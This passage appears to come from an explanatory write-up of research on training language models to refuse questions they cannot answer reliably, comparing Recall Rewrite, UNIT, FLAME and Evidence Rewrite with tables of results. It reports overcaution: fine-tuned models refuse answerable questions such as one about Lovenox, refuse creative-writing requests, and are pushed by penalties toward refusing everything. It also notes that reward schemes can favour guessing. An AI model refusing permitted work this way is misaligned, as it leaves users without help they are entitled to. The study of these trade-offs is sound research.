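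- UNIT removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability.
- Evidence Rewrite starts with the base model's own responses, as FLAME does, but removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.
- Recall Rewrite removes claims from the original responses if the base model can't consistently recall them.

FLAME and UNIT come from earlier work, while the other two are new. Recall Rewrite uses a second language model, GPT-5 mini, to split each response into claims and write five questions about each claim that requires knowledge. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

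One response correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten times, the base model answered 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the method removed the claim. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed the test, and 302 responses became refusals.

Becker and colleagues then asked each fine-tuned model about 500 varied entities from a test called WildHalu, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. They also asked for biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages. Language models split the responses into claims and checked them against evidence. The percentages below exclude refusals.

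| Method | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: claims supported | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 2 | 76.6% | 4 | 36.0% | 5,061 |
| FLAME | 6 | 73.0% | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 |
| UNIT | 0 | 81.2% | 3 | 45.1% | 5,043 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 80.1% | 6 | 42.3% | 3,663 |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 84.2% | 252 | 56.2% | 2,561 |

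Training with Recall Rewrite gave the most reliable answers, but the model refused to write half the biographies and produced about half as many supported claims as it did after standard fine-tuning. UNIT improved reliability without this loss. FLAME didn't help, probably because the base model's own responses already contained false claims.

Becker and colleagues also report FActScore, a measure that treats each refusal as fully supported. On biographies, it rose from 34.1 with standard fine-tuning to 76.4 with Recall Rewrite. About 50 of those 76.4 points come from refusals. The biographies the model did write averaged about 52%.

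The Recall Rewrite model refused to write biographies of 252 people, and most of these refusals were sensible. The model with standard fine-tuning answered for 248 of them, and in 224 cases fewer than 40% of its claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. The Recall Rewrite model's refusals on WildHalu were less selective. For example, it refused to describe the drug Lovenox, although all 21 claims the standard model made about the drug were correct.

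### What makes refusals spread to new questions

To test whether unknown claims cause the difference, Becker and colleagues trained three versions of the model on the same prompts. The training data for each version had 302 refusals and 1,777 other responses, and only the share of known claims in those other responses varied.

| Known claims in the training answers | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: claims supported |
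|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 45 | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 22 | 4 | 39.1% |

This is the study's strongest evidence that training on unknown claims encourages guessing. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other training answers contained just known claims refused many biography requests. The other two were trained to refuse questions about some unfamiliar facts and answer confidently about others, so familiarity was a poor predictor of when to refuse. However, the responses in the first version also contained more claims on average (16.5, compared with 13.8 and 12.6), and the experiment covered only one base model.

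The number of refusals in the training data also affects how often the model refuses. When Becker and colleagues reduced that number from 302 to 100 but kept the usual Recall Rewrite answers, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252.

A few hundred refusals may be enough if the base model already has features for familiar and unfamiliar names, like those Ferrando and colleagues found. Fine-tuning might then only need to connect those features to the response "I don't know". Becker and colleagues didn't examine activations, so this remains a guess.

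### Refusing questions that have answers

UnknownBench tests refusals more directly, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. One part, FalseQA, contains questions with false premises. Another, NEC, has questions about plausible concepts with invented names, which makes it the closest to a test of unseen entities. RefuNQ contains questions made unanswerable by replacing random nouns with nonexistent concepts.

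Precision is the share of refusals that concern unanswerable questions. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses. Because there are as many answerable questions as unanswerable ones, precision and recall also determine how many answerable questions the model refuses, which the last column shows.

| Test | Method | Precision | Recall | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
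| FalseQA | Standard fine-tuning | 83.1% | 56.6% | 12% |
| FalseQA | Recall Rewrite | 74.0% | 64.1% | 23% |
| NEC | Standard fine-tuning | 79.0% | 43.9% | 12% |
| NEC | Recall Rewrite | 71.4% | 66.3% | 27% |
| RefuNQ | Standard fine-tuning | 67.7% | 50.7% | 24% |
| RefuNQ | Recall Rewrite | 62.6% | 79.1% | 47% |

On NEC, Recall Rewrite increased refusals by 22 per 100 questions about invented concepts and by 15 per 100 answerable questions, a modest improvement in telling the two apart. On FalseQA, it added more mistakes than correct refusals, and accuracy fell from 72.6% to 70.8%.

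Becker and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Recall Rewrite had the highest F1 score on all three tests (68.7%, 68.8% and 69.9%), but a model that refused every question would score 66.7%, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. The F1 score alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a model refuses the right questions.

Some unnecessary refusals probably come from mistakes in the rewritten training data. Of the 302 refusals, 114 replaced responses that had lost at most a quarter of the claims that required knowledge, including seven that had lost none. One of those seven answered a simple logic puzzle about pizza. The resulting model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. Preventing the rewriter from refusing when it has removed nothing would be an easy improvement.

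### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Other stages of training usually follow fine-tuning. In preference optimisation, developers train the model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model generates responses and an automatic check determines the reward. Becker and colleagues tested the published version of OLMo 3 7B from each stage.

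| OLMo 3 7B after | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: claims supported | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 7 | 77.9% | 9 | 30.7% |
| Preference optimisation | 25 | 76.6% | 200 | 45.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 29 | 78.5% | 229 | 51.8% |

Most of the increase in refusals came from preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning added fewer, though it made the biographies the model still wrote somewhat more reliable. These results don't isolate the effect of rewarding abstention, because each stage also used different data and objectives. A better-controlled experiment would train copies of one model with different penalties for wrong answers.

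The threshold calculation suggests that training will favour guessing if developers reward a correct answer with one point and give nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained less than the models they came from. This would fit the prediction, although other changes in training could also explain it.

Penalizing wrong answers doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain sensibly. Suppose a model would answer 30 of 100 questions correctly but can't tell which ones. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and a refusal earns 0, each answer earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average. The best policy is then to refuse all 100, including the 30 it would get right. If the model could identify those 30, the same penalty would lead it to answer them and refuse only the other 70.

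Instructing a model to be more cautious has a similar drawback. Pan and colleagues gave five models a range of instructions for SimpleQA, a test of difficult factual questions. From the least to the most cautious runs, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose for every model, but the total number of correct answers fell.
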